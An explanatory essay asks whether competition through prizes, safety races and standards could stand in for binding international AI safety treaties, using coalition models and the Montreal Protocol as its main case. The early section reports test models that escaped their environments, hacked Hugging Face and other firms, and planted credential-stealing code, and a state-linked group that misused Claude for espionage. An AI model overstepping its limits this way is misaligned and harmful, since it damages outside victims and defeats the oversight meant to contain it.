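# Could technology competition substitute for binding international agreements on AI safety?

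## What a substitute for a treaty would have to do

AI safety is work to keep artificial intelligence from causing harm, whether by accident, through misuse, or because people lose control of a system. It includes testing a model before release, building safeguards into it, watching how it behaves in use, and sometimes waiting before building a more powerful one. All of this takes money or time. A few companies, most of them American or Chinese, build the most capable systems, and the US and Chinese governments are rivals. A failure in one of these systems can hurt people in countries that had no part in building it.

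States often handle dangers of this sort by treaty. Some analysts think a binding treaty on AI is unachievable, and others think it would be a mistake. Competition might serve some of the same purposes if states and firms paid for safety to win a prize, a market or influence over the rules. To judge this idea, readers need to know why states and firms spend too little on safety without a treaty, and how a treaty addresses that.

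### Why rivals gain from each other's safety spending

In July 2026 OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, an online library of AI models and software. According to Michigan Public's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?* (2026), the models had worked out that Hugging Face held the answer to their test. OpenAI's American competitor Anthropic then checked its records and found that its own models had hacked three real companies during tests. The earliest case dated from April, and neither Anthropic nor the victims had noticed. In one incident a model uploaded malicious code to a public registry for the programming language Python, and the code stole credentials from a security company that downloaded it.

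Anyone in any country can download from a public code registry. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the European Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic whether the breaches hit organisations in the EU. The British government's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, counted 19 attempts in one month by American models to compromise real people and organisations during cybersecurity tests, according to *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (Axios, 2026).

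Misuse crosses borders just as easily. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a group that the company believes is sponsored by the Chinese state tricked its Claude model into attacking about thirty organisations around the world, and got into a few of them. None of these incidents came close to a catastrophe. But a safeguard that had stopped the espionage group would have protected targets everywhere, including those outside the United States that had paid nothing for it.

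Economists call something a public good if it benefits everyone, including those who did not pay for it. *Why Cooperate?* (Whiteside 2009), a review of a book by the economist Scott Barrett, gives the classic example of a lighthouse, whose light serves all ships, and one ship's use of it leaves no less for the others. In *Climate Clubs to Overcome Free-Riding*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, the economist William Nordhaus gives a global example, the eradication of smallpox. Once the disease was gone, nobody could exclude any country from the benefit.

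A lower risk of a worldwide AI accident is a good of the same kind. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025) examine this comparison in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, but they note that the tools that lower the risk may not be public, which makes AI safety only partly a public good. A state might keep a testing method to itself, for example, because the method also gives it a technological edge.

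Free riding means enjoying a public good while leaving others to pay for it. Suppose, for example, that a testing programme costs $30 million and would spare each of two rival states $20 million in expected damage. The programme is worth having, because together they would gain $40 million for $30 million. But a state that pays for it alone ends up $10 million worse off, while its rival gains $20 million for nothing. Each does best to wait for the other, so the programme never starts. If the same total benefit were spread over more states, each one's share would be even smaller.

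Rival states have an even stronger incentive to spend less on safety. Blomquist and colleagues point out that a state may fear its competitor will put the money it saves on safety into offensive AI or economic advantage. If that happens, the careful state bears the cost of safety and also falls behind.

Companies face a version of the same problem within a country. Safety research tends to help a firm's competitors too, and its costs come up front. This is the usual argument for public grants, and *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) applies it to AI. A government can tax its citizens to fund the research, but no one can tax governments to do the same internationally.

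### Why states cannot simply be made to keep promises

International law binds a state only with its consent, so every agreement is voluntary. Nordhaus (2015), in *Climate Clubs*, calls this the "Westphalian dilemma", after the 1648 treaty from which the modern system of sovereign states descends. A state that has consented can also withdraw. The United States gave formal notice in 2019 that it was leaving the Paris Agreement on climate change, and *Potential Challenges to a Climate Club* (Pomerleau, 2020) notes that it could do so without penalty.

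An enforceable treaty is an agreement between states that makes leaving or cheating worse for a member than complying. There is no world police to punish members that leave or cheat, so the other members have to do it, usually by withholding something those states want. Nordhaus's main example is trade, where countries that keep their own tariffs low get access to each other's markets. When members have nothing like this to withhold, coalitions of states stay very small, with two or three members in his simplest model.

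AI adds difficulties of its own. McBride and Thierer (2025), in *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, oppose binding agreements outright. They argue that states cheat when their security or prosperity is at stake, and that catching them would require deep access to models, data and code, which competitors will not grant. Emery‑Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, are much more open to international control but accept much of this argument. They note that international inspectors mainly monitor the nuclear programmes of regional powers, and that the great powers have not submitted to anything as invasive. They also argue that a cyber weapon loses most of its value once an inspector has seen it, while explosives remain just as useful after being counted. They find no clear case in which the great powers held back a potent military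 technology without having a substitute.

I would not go as far as McBride and Thierer, who think such agreements will never bind illiberal states.

The United States and the Soviet Union worked together on methods for verifying nuclear commitments during the Cold War, as *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) recounts. But an AI treaty with real penalties is at best a distant prospect, whatever comes of the 2026 talks between the United States and China, so the alternatives are worth considering.

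### Three proposed substitutes

The simplest is an inducement prize, where a government or foundation announces a reward in advance and pays it to whoever first solves a stated problem, such as developing a reliable test for a particular danger. In an advance market commitment, the sponsor instead makes a binding promise to buy or subsidise a product that meets set criteria once it exists.

Another proposal is a race to build safety technology, meaning tests, safeguards, monitoring tools and alignment methods (ways of getting a system to do what people intend) that lower the risk from AI. The hope is that the safest supplier will profit and that others will then buy or copy its technology. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, reject the idea of a winnable AI race with China but also want the United States to lead by offering the safest and most reliable AI.

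Standards competition is rivalry between states, firms or technical bodies over whose rules others will adopt. The winner's firms already comply with those rules, while other firms have to adapt. McBride and Thierer describe how the EU has exported its digital regulations this way. The White House declared in its AI Action Plan that the country with the largest AI ecosystem "will set global AI standards".

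### The case for them, and the main doubt

None of the three requires a state to sign anything, admit an inspector or trust a rival's word, so the obstacles that prevent a treaty mostly disappear. Each participant acts because it benefits from doing so.

States sometimes supply public goods on these terms. Another review of Barrett's *Why Cooperate?* gives the example of satellite navigation, which a single country can build for its own reasons and which then serves everybody. This requires that the country's own benefit exceed the whole cost. Blomquist and colleagues call such goods "single best-shot", because one success is enough, and suggest that some technical breakthroughs in AI safety might qualify. They contrast them with "weakest link" goods, where the least careful participant sets the risk for all, and with goods that depend on the sum of everyone's efforts. A prize suits a best-shot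 problem well but does much less for a weakest-link problem, since the least careful developer may ignore the winning invention.

AI know-how also spreads quickly. Arbel and Tokson argue that a lead in AI does not last. Their example is OpenAI's first reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI released it in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had mastered the approach four months later. This spread is welcome for safety, since one country's safety discovery could improve its rivals' systems too. But DeepSeek followed OpenAI because the technique made its models better, and a rival will copy a safeguard only if it sees a similar gain.

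The main doubt is therefore that competition may fund only the safety work that states and firms want anyway and leave the rest undone. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) identifies research that rivals can share at little risk because it gives nobody much of an edge, and compares it to Boeing and Airbus cooperating on aviation safety. The same lack of an edge is a reason why nobody would race to produce this research.

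Failure to use existing safety methods may be a bigger problem than a lack of new ones. Bengio and colleagues, whose document draws on more than a hundred contributors from 13 countries, judge that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents. The Hugging Face break-in is an example. Colin Shea-Blymyer, a researcher at Georgetown University, told the reporters that OpenAI could have had a second AI system watch the output of the one under test. A prize for a better monitor would not have helped, because the company did not use the monitoring already available.

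### Four kinds of safety investment

This doubt matters more for some kinds of safety investment than for others. There are four kinds, which differ in who has a reason to pay for them.

Protection that a state wants for itself is the easiest to fund. An electricity company might use an AI model to find and patch flaws in its control software before an attacker finds them. Its government would want that done even without a treaty, and if the patch goes into software used worldwide, rival states benefit too. Victims will take such protection from wherever they can get it. Michigan Public reports that Hugging Face turned to a model from the Chinese firm Z.ai after Anthropic's models refused to help it analyse the attack on it.

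Customers will pay for some kinds of safety. Few firms want an AI agent that forwards confidential files because a stranger hid an instruction in an incoming email, and Bengio and colleagues count worries about reliability and security among the main obstacles to the adoption of agents. But customers pay to reduce their own risk, and have much less reason to pay for a safeguard that protects a stranger in another country. Blomquist and colleagues add that work on reliability often makes a system more capable too, which lets a developer present an ordinary product race as a safety race.

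Verification means checking from outside that a party does what it promised. Rivals could check each other with tools such as data-centre chips that record how much computing a training run used, so that an outsider could confirm it stayed under an agreed limit without seeing the model. Bengio and colleagues want research on this general kind of hardware, and *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* names verification as a suitable area for joint work. But hardly anyone will buy such tools until somebody has made a promise worth checking, and rivals are slow to make such promises without a way to check them. A prize might help by rewarding developers before there are buyers.

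The hardest case is pacing, in which governments or companies deliberately limit how fast the most capable systems develop. A company might, for example, hold back a finished model for three months of extra tests while a competitor releases its own. According to *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026), the benefits of such caution spread widely while the burden falls on whoever slows down, so everyone prefers that someone else go first. Restraint produces nothing to patent or sell, and it is hard to see what a prize would reward. Competition also encourages speed. Arbel and Tokson quote Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, as saying that "speed wins" in military AI.

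### Four questions to put to each case

Governments and firms have faced similar problems in pollution, shipping, vaccines and weapons, both with and without treaties. These cases can be compared with each other and with AI by asking four questions.

1. Who pays, and why? If the payer would have spent the money anyway, the prize or race has added nothing. If the payer spends only because of a law or a penalty, competition alone did not do the work.

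2. Does the result spread to rivals? An invention can stay secret, cost too much, or offer a rival nothing it wants. For a danger that crosses borders, a safeguard that stops at the inventor's frontier does only part of the job.

3. Can anyone check that rivals use it? An operator can switch off a software safeguard without anybody abroad noticing. Even at home, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), policymakers have limited information about how developers test and monitor their systems.

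4. What happens to a state that stays out? An enforceable treaty makes staying out expensive. A substitute has to get the same effect from self-interest, so that the outsider loses customers, protection or a say in the rules. Where the safety in question is restraint on speed, the outsider gains instead, because it moves ahead while the others wait.

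## Why voluntary agreements stay small: the coalition model

In the early 1990s, economists began to ask how many countries would join an environmental agreement if nobody could punish those that stayed out. The usual answer was two or three, as in Nordhaus's simplest model. The argument applies to any public good that depends on everyone's combined effort, so it covers much of AI safety.

Carraro and Siniscalco (1993), in *Strategies for the International Protection of the Environment*, argued that a coalition must leave its members better off than they would be with no agreement, and that nobody may gain by free riding. In an earlier version of the paper, they found that only a small number of countries would cooperate under these conditions. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, reached a similar result with a model in which self-interest determines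 how many countries sign, what they promise and what the outsiders do. An agreement in this model is stable, and needs no higher authority to enforce it, if no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining.

### Ten countries and one public good

Suppose there are N identical countries, and each chooses an effort q, such as how much safety testing it pays for. Every country gains Q, the sum of all their efforts, whoever made them. A country's own effort costs it q²/2, so each further unit costs more than the last. Its payoff is

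Q − q²/2.

A country acting alone counts only its own benefit. At effort level q, another unit of effort brings it 1 and costs it about q, so it stops at q = 1. A coalition of k countries maximizes its members' combined payoff. Each unit of effort benefits all k members, so each member raises its effort to q = k. Outsiders stay at q = 1.

With ten countries, the payoffs look like this:

| Coalition size | Each member's effort | Total effort | Each member's payoff | Each outsider's payoff |
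|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | 10 | – | 9.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 12 | 10 | 11.5 |
| 3 | 3 | 16 | 11.5 | 15.5 |
| 4 | 4 | 22 | 14 | 21.5 |
| 5 | 5 | 30 | 17.5 | 29.5 |
| 9 | 9 | 82 | 41.5 | 81.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 50 | – |

Barrett's 1995 report for the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), *The economics of international agreements*, contains the same example with every payoff 400 times as large.

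If all ten countries cooperate, each gets 50, compared with 9.5 if none do. But when three countries are in the coalition, an outsider gets 15.5 and would get only 14 as the fourth member, so it stays out. Countries also have a reason to leave a full coalition. A country that left would raise its payoff from 50 to 81.5, because it would save nearly all its costs and still benefit from the efforts of the other nine.

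The general rule takes one line of algebra. A country that joins as the k-th member raises its own effort from 1 to k. The k − 1 existing members each add one unit, because they now count the newcomer's benefit as well. Total effort therefore rises by 2(k − 1), while the newcomer's cost rises by (k² − 1)/2. Its gain from joining is

2(k − 1) − (k² − 1)/2 = (k − 1)(3 − k)/2.

This is positive for the second member, zero for the third and negative for every later one. Three is therefore the largest stable coalition. (Two is stable as well, since a third country would be indifferent. Barrett assumes that an indifferent country joins.)

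With a coalition of three, the ten countries together get 143, compared with 95 if nobody cooperates and 500 if everyone does. The coalition captures about an eighth of the possible gain, and most of that goes to countries outside it. Barrett admits that it is unclear how the three would be chosen, since each country would rather be one of the seven outside.

N does not appear in the formula, so a world of 200 countries would also produce a coalition of three. *On International Cooperation* (Harstad 2024), a survey of this literature, shows that the coalition's size also does not depend on the size of the benefit or the cost. When each unit of effort is worth more, the coalition asks more of its members, and the cost of belonging rises as fast as the gain. In this model, a more dangerous kind of AI would not bring more countries into the agreement.

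A country gains 31.5 by leaving the full coalition, so an enforceable treaty would keep all ten countries in if it imposed a larger penalty for leaving, such as a loss of trade.

### Ways to get more than three

Harstad notes that many real agreements are much larger than the model predicts, which economists have called a paradox. Part of the explanation is that the predicted size of three depends on the shape of the costs and benefits. With other shapes, Barrett finds stable coalitions of anything from no countries to all of them. But when many countries are involved, large coalitions appear only where countries acting alone would do almost as much as they would together. A treaty with 150 signatories may therefore mostly require what they would have done without it.

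Another way to get a larger coalition is to ask for less. In the example, members of a coalition give each other's benefits the same weight as their own. Suppose instead that they give each other's benefits two-ninths of that weight. Then all ten countries can belong. Each makes an effort of 3 and gets 25.5, and no country gains by leaving, because it would still get 25.5. The total is 255, much more than the strict coalition of three achieves. Harstad derives the general result and argues that modest agreements can leave everyone better off. For AI, this favours weak promises from many states over strong promises from a few, at least where efforts add up. Where one careless developer is enough to cause an accident, weak promises from everyone may achieve very little.

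In the basic model, a country that leaves expects everyone else to stay, but countries might also look further ahead. Suppose one member of a five-country coalition considers leaving. The remaining four would not be stable, so another would leave, and the first would end up outside a coalition of three with a payoff of 15.5. It gets 17.5 as a member of the five, so it stays. Harstad reports that the stable sizes under such foresight are 3, 5, 8, 13 and so on, so with ten countries, a coalition of eight could hold together. This only works if each member believes that its departure would lead others to leave, and governments often convince themselves that it wouldn't.

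Carraro and Siniscalco (1993) considered letting coalition members use their gains to pay outsiders to join. In principle, this can bring in every country. But they note that expanding a coalition this way needs some form of commitment, which sovereign states have trouble giving.

The most serious objection is that countries interact repeatedly, so they can threaten to stop cooperating if anyone cheats. Barrett's FAO report shows that this threat could in theory sustain cooperation among any number of countries, provided they care enough about the future. But nobody would carry it out. If one of the ten cheats, the other nine can either punish it by ending their own cooperation, which leaves them with 9.5 each, or carry on without it and get 41.5 each. They would rather carry on, or let the cheat back in, and the cheat knows this beforehand. When Barrett allows only threats that countries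 would not want to renegotiate, large groups again achieve little. Small groups do much better, which matters a great deal for AI.

### Adopting a technology instead of making an effort

Barrett (2006), in *Climate Treaties and "Breakthrough" Technologies*, asked whether agreements to adopt a technology would help if agreements about effort stay small.

Suppose again that there are ten countries, and that a safety technology costs its adopter 2.9 and gives every country, including the adopter, a benefit of 1. No country adopts it alone, because it would pay 2.9 to get 1. A pair would not adopt it either, because each adoption is worth only 2 to the pair. But each adoption is worth 3 to a coalition of three, slightly more than it costs. So three countries adopt, and each gets 3 − 2.9 = 0.1, while the seven outsiders get 3 each at no cost. If one of the three left, the other two would stop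 adopting and it would get 0, so all three stay. A fourth country would get 1.1 by joining and 3 by staying out, so it stays out. If all ten adopted, each would get 7.1.

The number of members rises with the cost of adoption. At a cost of 6.5, it takes seven countries to make adoption worthwhile, and at 9.5 it takes all ten. But the ten would then gain only 0.5 each, so the agreement includes every country only when it brings them little benefit. Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, found in a related model that even three countries cannot sustain full cooperation on some problems, while 200 could on others.

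A technology treaty does better if the cost falls as more countries adopt. Economists call this increasing returns. Suppose that the cost is still 2.9 for a lone adopter but falls by 0.3 for each other country that has adopted. A country deciding on its own now faces these choices:

| Others that have adopted | Cost of adopting | Own gain from adopting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.9 | −1.9 |
| 3 | 2.0 | −1.0 |
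| 6 | 1.1 | −0.1 |
| 7 | 0.8 | +0.2 |
| 8 | 0.5 | +0.5 |
| 9 | 0.2 | +0.8 |

The tipping point is seven countries. Once that many have adopted the technology, each of the other three gains by following. After that, no country wants to go back, because one that dropped the technology would save 0.2 and lose 1. All ten end up with 9.8, and the agreement needs no penalties.

All of this depends on each adoption making the next more attractive. If the cost stays at 2.9, the tenth country has as much reason to free ride as the first. A lower constant cost doesn't create a tipping point either. At 1.5 each country still stays out, and at 0.9 each adopts immediately without any agreement.

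The difficulty is getting seven countries to adopt. When nobody has adopted, no country wants to start, so universal adoption and no adoption are both stable. *Tipping climate negotiations* (2012) uses the term "tipping set" for a group whose switch would lead everyone else to switch, and in this example any seven countries would be enough. They could sign an agreement that takes effect only when seven have ratified it, so no country would risk adopting with too few others.

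Adoption takes years in practice, so expectations matter. Narita and Wagner (2017), in *Strategic uncertainty, indeterminacy, and the formation of international environmental agreements*, extended Barrett's model to a case in which some countries can adopt early and others only later. The early countries might lose by adopting if the later ones don't follow, and the later ones have no reason to follow if the early ones hold back. Whether adoption spreads can therefore depend on what countries expect each other to do. In the example, the seventh country loses 0.1 by adopting if the last three stay out, but its payoff rises from 6 to 9.8 if they follow. Narita and Wagner suggest that a distant, non-binding target can help by giving countries a reason to expect that others will eventually adopt.

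Some AI safety measures may get cheaper or more useful with each adopter. A common way for AI agents to identify themselves to websites probably would, since each site that recognises the credential makes it more useful to the next developer. Shared formats for test results might too. Safeguards against misuse are less promising, because refusing dangerous requests takes much the same engineering whether one company or ten do it.

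Pacing works the opposite way. The more states slow down, the larger the lead a state gains by continuing at full speed, so the last to join gives up the most, and there is no tipping point.

### Agreements to pay for research

Barrett took the cost of adopting the technology as given. In 2010, the economists Michael Hoel and Aart de Zeeuw reached a more hopeful conclusion by letting that cost depend on how much countries spend on research. In their model, a coalition can fund research until the technology is cheap enough that outsiders adopt it out of self-interest.

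Suppose research costing 10 would cut the price of the safety technology from 2.9 to 0.9. Every country would then adopt it unprompted, and each would gain 10 − 0.9 = 9.1 before paying for any research. One country would not fund the research alone, since it would pay 10 to gain 9.1. But two countries splitting the bill would each come out 4.1 ahead, and neither would leave, because the project would collapse without either of them. All ten countries would use the technology, though the coalition would have only two members. This is the best argument for a safety race or a prize, because only a couple of willing sponsors need to pay.

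It depends on research bringing the price below what the technology is worth to each adopter by itself. If the price had fallen only to 1.2, everyone would still have waited for someone else to adopt. Jaakkola and van der Ploeg, in *Non-cooperative and Cooperative Climate Policies with Anticipated Breakthrough Technology*, describe double free riding, in which countries leave each other both to cut emissions and to pay for the research that would make cutting them cheaper.

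Buchner and Carraro (2004), in *Economic and environmental effectiveness of a technology-based climate protocol*, simulated countries cooperating on climate technology instead of emissions, using a model where innovation responds to policy and spreads between countries. The technology agreements were more likely to be self-enforcing than agreements to cut emissions, which supports Barrett's hope. But although emissions per unit of output fell, the shared technology also made economies grow faster, and total emissions rose. Buchner and Carraro conclude that cooperation on technology may not be enough without a commitment to control emissions.

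Something similar could happen with AI. Shared safety research could make each use of an AI system less likely to go wrong, but also make people willing to use it for many more things, including riskier ones. If use grows faster than the accident rate falls, accidents increase. A simulation of energy use can't show whether this would happen, but it is a good reason to ask how a safety race affects total risk as well as the safety of each product.

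### How investing early can backfire

Countries can also invest in safety before any agreement exists, but this weakens their position in later talks. A country that has already built a lot of wind power can cut emissions cheaply, so the others ask it to cut more. Harstad calls this the hold-up problem. In his model, countries first invest in green technology and then negotiate limits on emissions. Every country ends up consuming the same amount of energy, whatever it invested, so the country with more wind power gets the tighter limit and keeps only part of the return on an investment it paid for in full.

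Countries anticipate this and invest less. They also expect the talks to reduce the damage from climate change, which makes their own investment seem less urgent. Harstad shows that they can end up investing less than they would if no talks were planned. If the technology is expensive enough, everyone is worse off than if they had never planned to negotiate. As evidence that governments think this way, he cites a 2008 New York Times report in which countries seeking concessions complained that Denmark had an advantage because it already used so much renewable energy.

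Something similar could happen with AI. A government that had already built good testing laboratories would spend less to comply with strict testing rules, so its rival could demand more in return for accepting them too. A state that expects a treaty might therefore delay its own safety spending. This would be a drawback of treating competition as a stopgap until a treaty is reached, although no one seems to have measured the effect for AI.

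The remedy in Harstad's model is to set long-lasting limits before countries invest, so that they have time to invest and know that nobody will penalise them for it. The hold-up problem can also deter countries from leaving. If one leaves, the remaining members can switch to short agreements until it returns, which reduces investment and hurts everyone, including the country that left. Under some conditions, this threat supports a coalition much larger than three countries.

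Investment also affects whether countries keep their promises. Harstad, Lancia and Russo (2019), in *Compliance Technology and Self-Enforcing Agreements*, study countries that repeatedly invest in technology and then decide how much to pollute. They point out that it is harder to motivate countries to comply than to join, because a country that cheats benefits from the others' efforts until they notice. Green technology helps, because a country with plenty of wind power gains little by burning more coal. The best self-enforcing agreement may therefore require countries to invest more than would otherwise be sensible, and require the most from the countries most tempted to cheat, which are usually the ones negotiators excuse.

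Retaliation complicates this. The agreement relies on the threat that if one country cheats, the others will go back to polluting, but a country with abundant clean energy would have little reason to do so. In the later paper *Policies and Instruments for Self-Enforcing Treaties*, Harstad, Lancia and Russo find that when green technology is cheap, countries may have to limit or tax investment in it to keep the threat credible. The equivalent in AI would be a state so committed to careful testing that it would continue whatever its rival did, which would give the rival no reason to be careful in return.

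The 2019 paper also warns against investing too much in adaptation, meaning technology that shields a country from the damage. A well-protected country has less to lose when cooperation fails. Protecting a national power grid against AI-assisted attacks is worthwhile, but it could make a government care less about the risks its companies create abroad.

### When there are only two players

A model with ten identical countries poorly represents advanced AI, since American and Chinese companies build most of the strongest systems. The model is much more encouraging with N = 2. If both states cooperate, each makes an effort of 2 and gets 4 − 2 = 2. If the agreement breaks down openly, each falls back to an effort of 1 and gets 2 − 0.5 = 1.5. Neither wants to leave, because it would lose the other's extra effort and there is no third country to keep supplying the good.

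However, if one state secretly drops its effort to 1 while the other continues at 2, total effort is 3. The cheating state gets 3 − 0.5 = 2.5 and the honest state gets only 1. So each state would keep an agreement only if the other could check its compliance.

How closely states need to monitor each other depends on how much each values the future. A state that cheats gains 0.5 this year, but if the other state notices and the agreement ends, the cheating state loses 0.5 in every later year. If detection is certain, neither state gains by cheating as long as each values next year's payoff at least half as much as this year's. If the chance of detecting a year's cheating is p, each state has to value next year's payoff at least 1/(1 + p) times as much as this year's. That threshold is 80 per cent when the chance of detection is one in four, and 91 per cent when it is one in ten. With no chance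 of detection, a state gains by cheating however patient it is. Harstad likewise concludes that better monitoring allows deeper commitments, for any number of countries.

With two states, the threat of punishment can also remain credible even if the injured state is tempted to forgive. After catching a cheat, the injured state could cut its effort to 1 for a year while the cheat makes its full effort of 2, and then both could return to normal. The injured state gets 2.5 in that year, so it has no reason to end the punishment early. The cheat accepts the punishment to restore the agreement if it values next year at least half as much as this one.

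A real agreement among a few countries worked on similar lines. In 1911 the United States, Russia, Japan and Britain (for Canada) signed a treaty to stop hunters from killing fur seals at sea, a practice that had nearly wiped out the herds. Barrett's FAO report describes how the treaty held together. Russia and the United States, where the seals bred, gave Japan and Canada a share of the skins. Officials of each country could board and search the others' ships. If members could not settle a violation, any one of them could end the treaty with nine months' notice, which would have brought back unrestricted hunting at sea.

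But the two-player example leaves out the advantage of being ahead, which rivals in AI care about most. Suppose that cheating also brings a one-time advantage worth 4, such as a few months' lead in a military application. Even if cheating is certain to be detected, each state must now value next year's payoff at no less than 90 per cent of this year's to keep the agreement, which is demanding but possible.

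Suppose instead that the lead lasts and is worth more than 0.5 a year to the state that has it. A state that breaks the agreement then gets more than 2 every year, even after its rival has noticed and responded. It would leave openly, so inspections would not prevent this. Patience makes leaving more attractive, because a patient state cares more about a lasting lead. The agreement's survival therefore depends heavily on how long an AI lead lasts. DeepSeek took four months to catch up with OpenAI's reasoning model, which suggests that leads are short, but a lead could last much longer if AI systems did enough of the research on their successors. Several researchers have explored this with more detailed models of AI races. A government might break an agreement because it believes, even wrongly, that a lead will last, or because it fears that its rival believes this.

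## The ozone treaty: trade bans and replacement chemicals

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is a large agreement that worked, although the coalition model suggests that large agreements usually achieve little. It limits chemicals that destroy ozone, a gas high in the atmosphere that absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet radiation. Every country has joined. By 2007 global emissions of these chemicals had fallen by more than 95 per cent, as the legal scholar Cass Sunstein reported in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007).

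Chemical companies also found replacements faster and more cheaply than they had forecast. Some people conclude that new technology solved the problem and the treaty only formalized the result. If they are right, competition to build AI safety technology might also work without a treaty.

### From a warning to a treaty

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are cheap, stable, non-toxic and non-flammable, so manufacturers used them to cool refrigerators, propel sprays, blow foam and clean electronics. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that CFCs were stable enough to drift unchanged into the upper atmosphere. Ultraviolet light would break them apart there, releasing chlorine that would destroy ozone in a chain reaction. Scientists had already linked ozone loss to skin cancer.

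American shoppers cut their demand for aerosol sprays by more than half, and in 1978 the US government banned CFCs in non-essential sprays. Canada, Sweden and Norway took similar steps. These changes cost little because pump sprays and roll-ons did the same job. The CFCs used in refrigeration were harder to replace, and when the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed in 1980 to freeze other uses of CFCs, industry blocked it. Most European governments refused to ban CFCs even in sprays. Britain earned foreign currency by exporting CFCs, and its main producer, Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI), heavily influenced the government.

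In March 1985 states agreed on the Vienna Convention, which committed them to research but not to any cuts. Two months later British scientists reported a "hole" in the ozone layer over Antarctica, where ozone had fallen by about 40 per cent since 1957. The United States later pressed for a 95 per cent cut in CFCs, while the European Community wanted a freeze. In Montreal in September 1987 they agreed to halve production and consumption of the five main CFCs from their 1986 levels by 1998.

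Members soon went much further. In London in 1990 they agreed to end production and use of the main CFCs by 2000, and in Copenhagen in 1992 they brought the date for rich countries forward to the end of 1995. An unusual rule helped them move this fast, as the OECD explained in *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997). When members lower the limit on a chemical that the treaty already covers, the new limit binds all of them six months later without ratification. Only adding a new chemical requires fresh ratification. Members have always made these decisions to lower limits by consensus, but the rules allow a two-thirds majority to overrule the rest. So a government that signed up to halve its CFC use also accepted that the others might later vote to make it stop entirely.

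### Why states joined and stayed

The treaty could take effect only after at least eleven states, accounting for two-thirds of the world's 1986 consumption, had ratified it. This minimum meant no government risked limiting its own industry while most of its competitors carried on as before. The treaty could therefore start with a small group of states, provided the group included large users. The treaty took effect in January 1989.

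The treaty put pressure on non-members mainly through trade restrictions. *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (British Foreign and Commonwealth Office, 1990) required members to stop buying CFCs from non-members within a year, and developing-country members to stop selling to them from 1993. Later amendments extended the export ban to all members. Members also drew up a list of products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators, car air conditioners and fire extinguishers, and had to stop importing them from non-members. From 1993 a country that exported CFCs to a non-member had to count them as its own consumption, which gave exporters a reason to persuade their customers to join. The import bans did not apply to non-members that could prove they were respecting the limits.

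The trade bans stopped factories from moving to countries outside the treaty and exporting back to members, which would have undone the cuts. They also made staying out more expensive with each new member, because outsiders had fewer countries to sell to. In the ten-country example, suppose adoption still costs a country 2.9 and gives it a benefit of 1, but each member's import ban costs an outsider 0.3. An outsider then does better to join once seven countries are members, so a trade ban can create a tipping point even if the technology never gets cheaper.

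Members also had good reason to carry out this threat. In the basic coalition model, members punish cheating by no longer protecting the public good, which hurts them too. A trade ban mostly hurts the outsider, and a company that had paid to switch to costlier chemicals would want its government to keep cheap CFC goods out. Barrett (2009), in *Negotiating the Next Climate Change Treaty*, describes the sanctions as so credible that members never had to use them.

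Members of the treaty had also promised to consider banning goods made with CFCs but not containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with CFC solvents. In 1993 their technical panel advised against such a ban, because the solvents often left no trace, and testing for any traces that remained would cost more than it was worth. Governments trying to keep out AI products developed without proper safety tests would face a similar difficulty, since it is hard to tell from a finished product how it was developed.

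Even so, the possibility of such a ban seems to have mattered. South Korea exported $13.5 billion of electronics in 1989, mostly through industries that depended on American and European buyers. It joined in 1992 even though its own CFC production was growing quickly and could probably have met all its needs, and even though it expected switching away from CFCs to cost far more than any aid it would receive.

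Trade bans alone did little to attract poorer countries. Those using less than 0.3 kilograms of the controlled chemicals per person could delay each step of the treaty's controls by ten years, which caused little damage to the ozone layer at first because they used so little. Even so, very few developing countries apart from Mexico had joined by 1990.

India used about 2,400 tonnes of CFCs and halons (related chemicals for fighting fires) in 1986, while the United States used 364,000. India planned to expand production as more of its people bought refrigerators, and saw no reason to pay to fix a problem that rich countries had caused. Together, India and China had nearly 40 per cent of the world's population, so growth in their use of these chemicals could eventually have cancelled out cuts elsewhere.

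At the London meeting in 1990, rich countries agreed to create the Multilateral Fund, which pays developing countries' extra costs of switching to other chemicals. Economists call such transfers side payments. The fund started with $160 million for three years, plus $80 million to cover India and China if they joined. Rich and poor countries each have seven seats on the committee that runs it, and a vote passes only with a two-thirds majority on both sides.

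India joined in 1992. Inside Climate News, in *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*, says India changed course because its potential export market was shrinking as other countries joined and because the fund would help pay for the switch. The grace period made joining even easier. India's consumption nearly tripled between 1986 and 1994, entirely within the rules, and China's nearly doubled.

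The OECD concluded that the fund brought India and China into the treaty, after which the trade bans gave almost every other country a reason to join. It also admitted that nobody can separate the effects of the bans, the fund, the delay and growing public concern. Membership became universal in 2009, according to the Climate Leadership Council's *An International Climate Success Story*.

### Which came first, the treaty or the substitutes?

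DuPont, an American company and then the world's largest CFC producer, changed its position in 1986. In the 1970s, a DuPont executive had told a Senate panel that the ozone theory was "purely speculative", and the company lobbied against strict limits on CFCs. It took CFCs out of its own sprays to protect its image and, like some competitors, began research on substitutes. The companies dropped this research around 1981 because they expected substitutes to cost two to five times as much as CFCs and saw little sign of new regulation.

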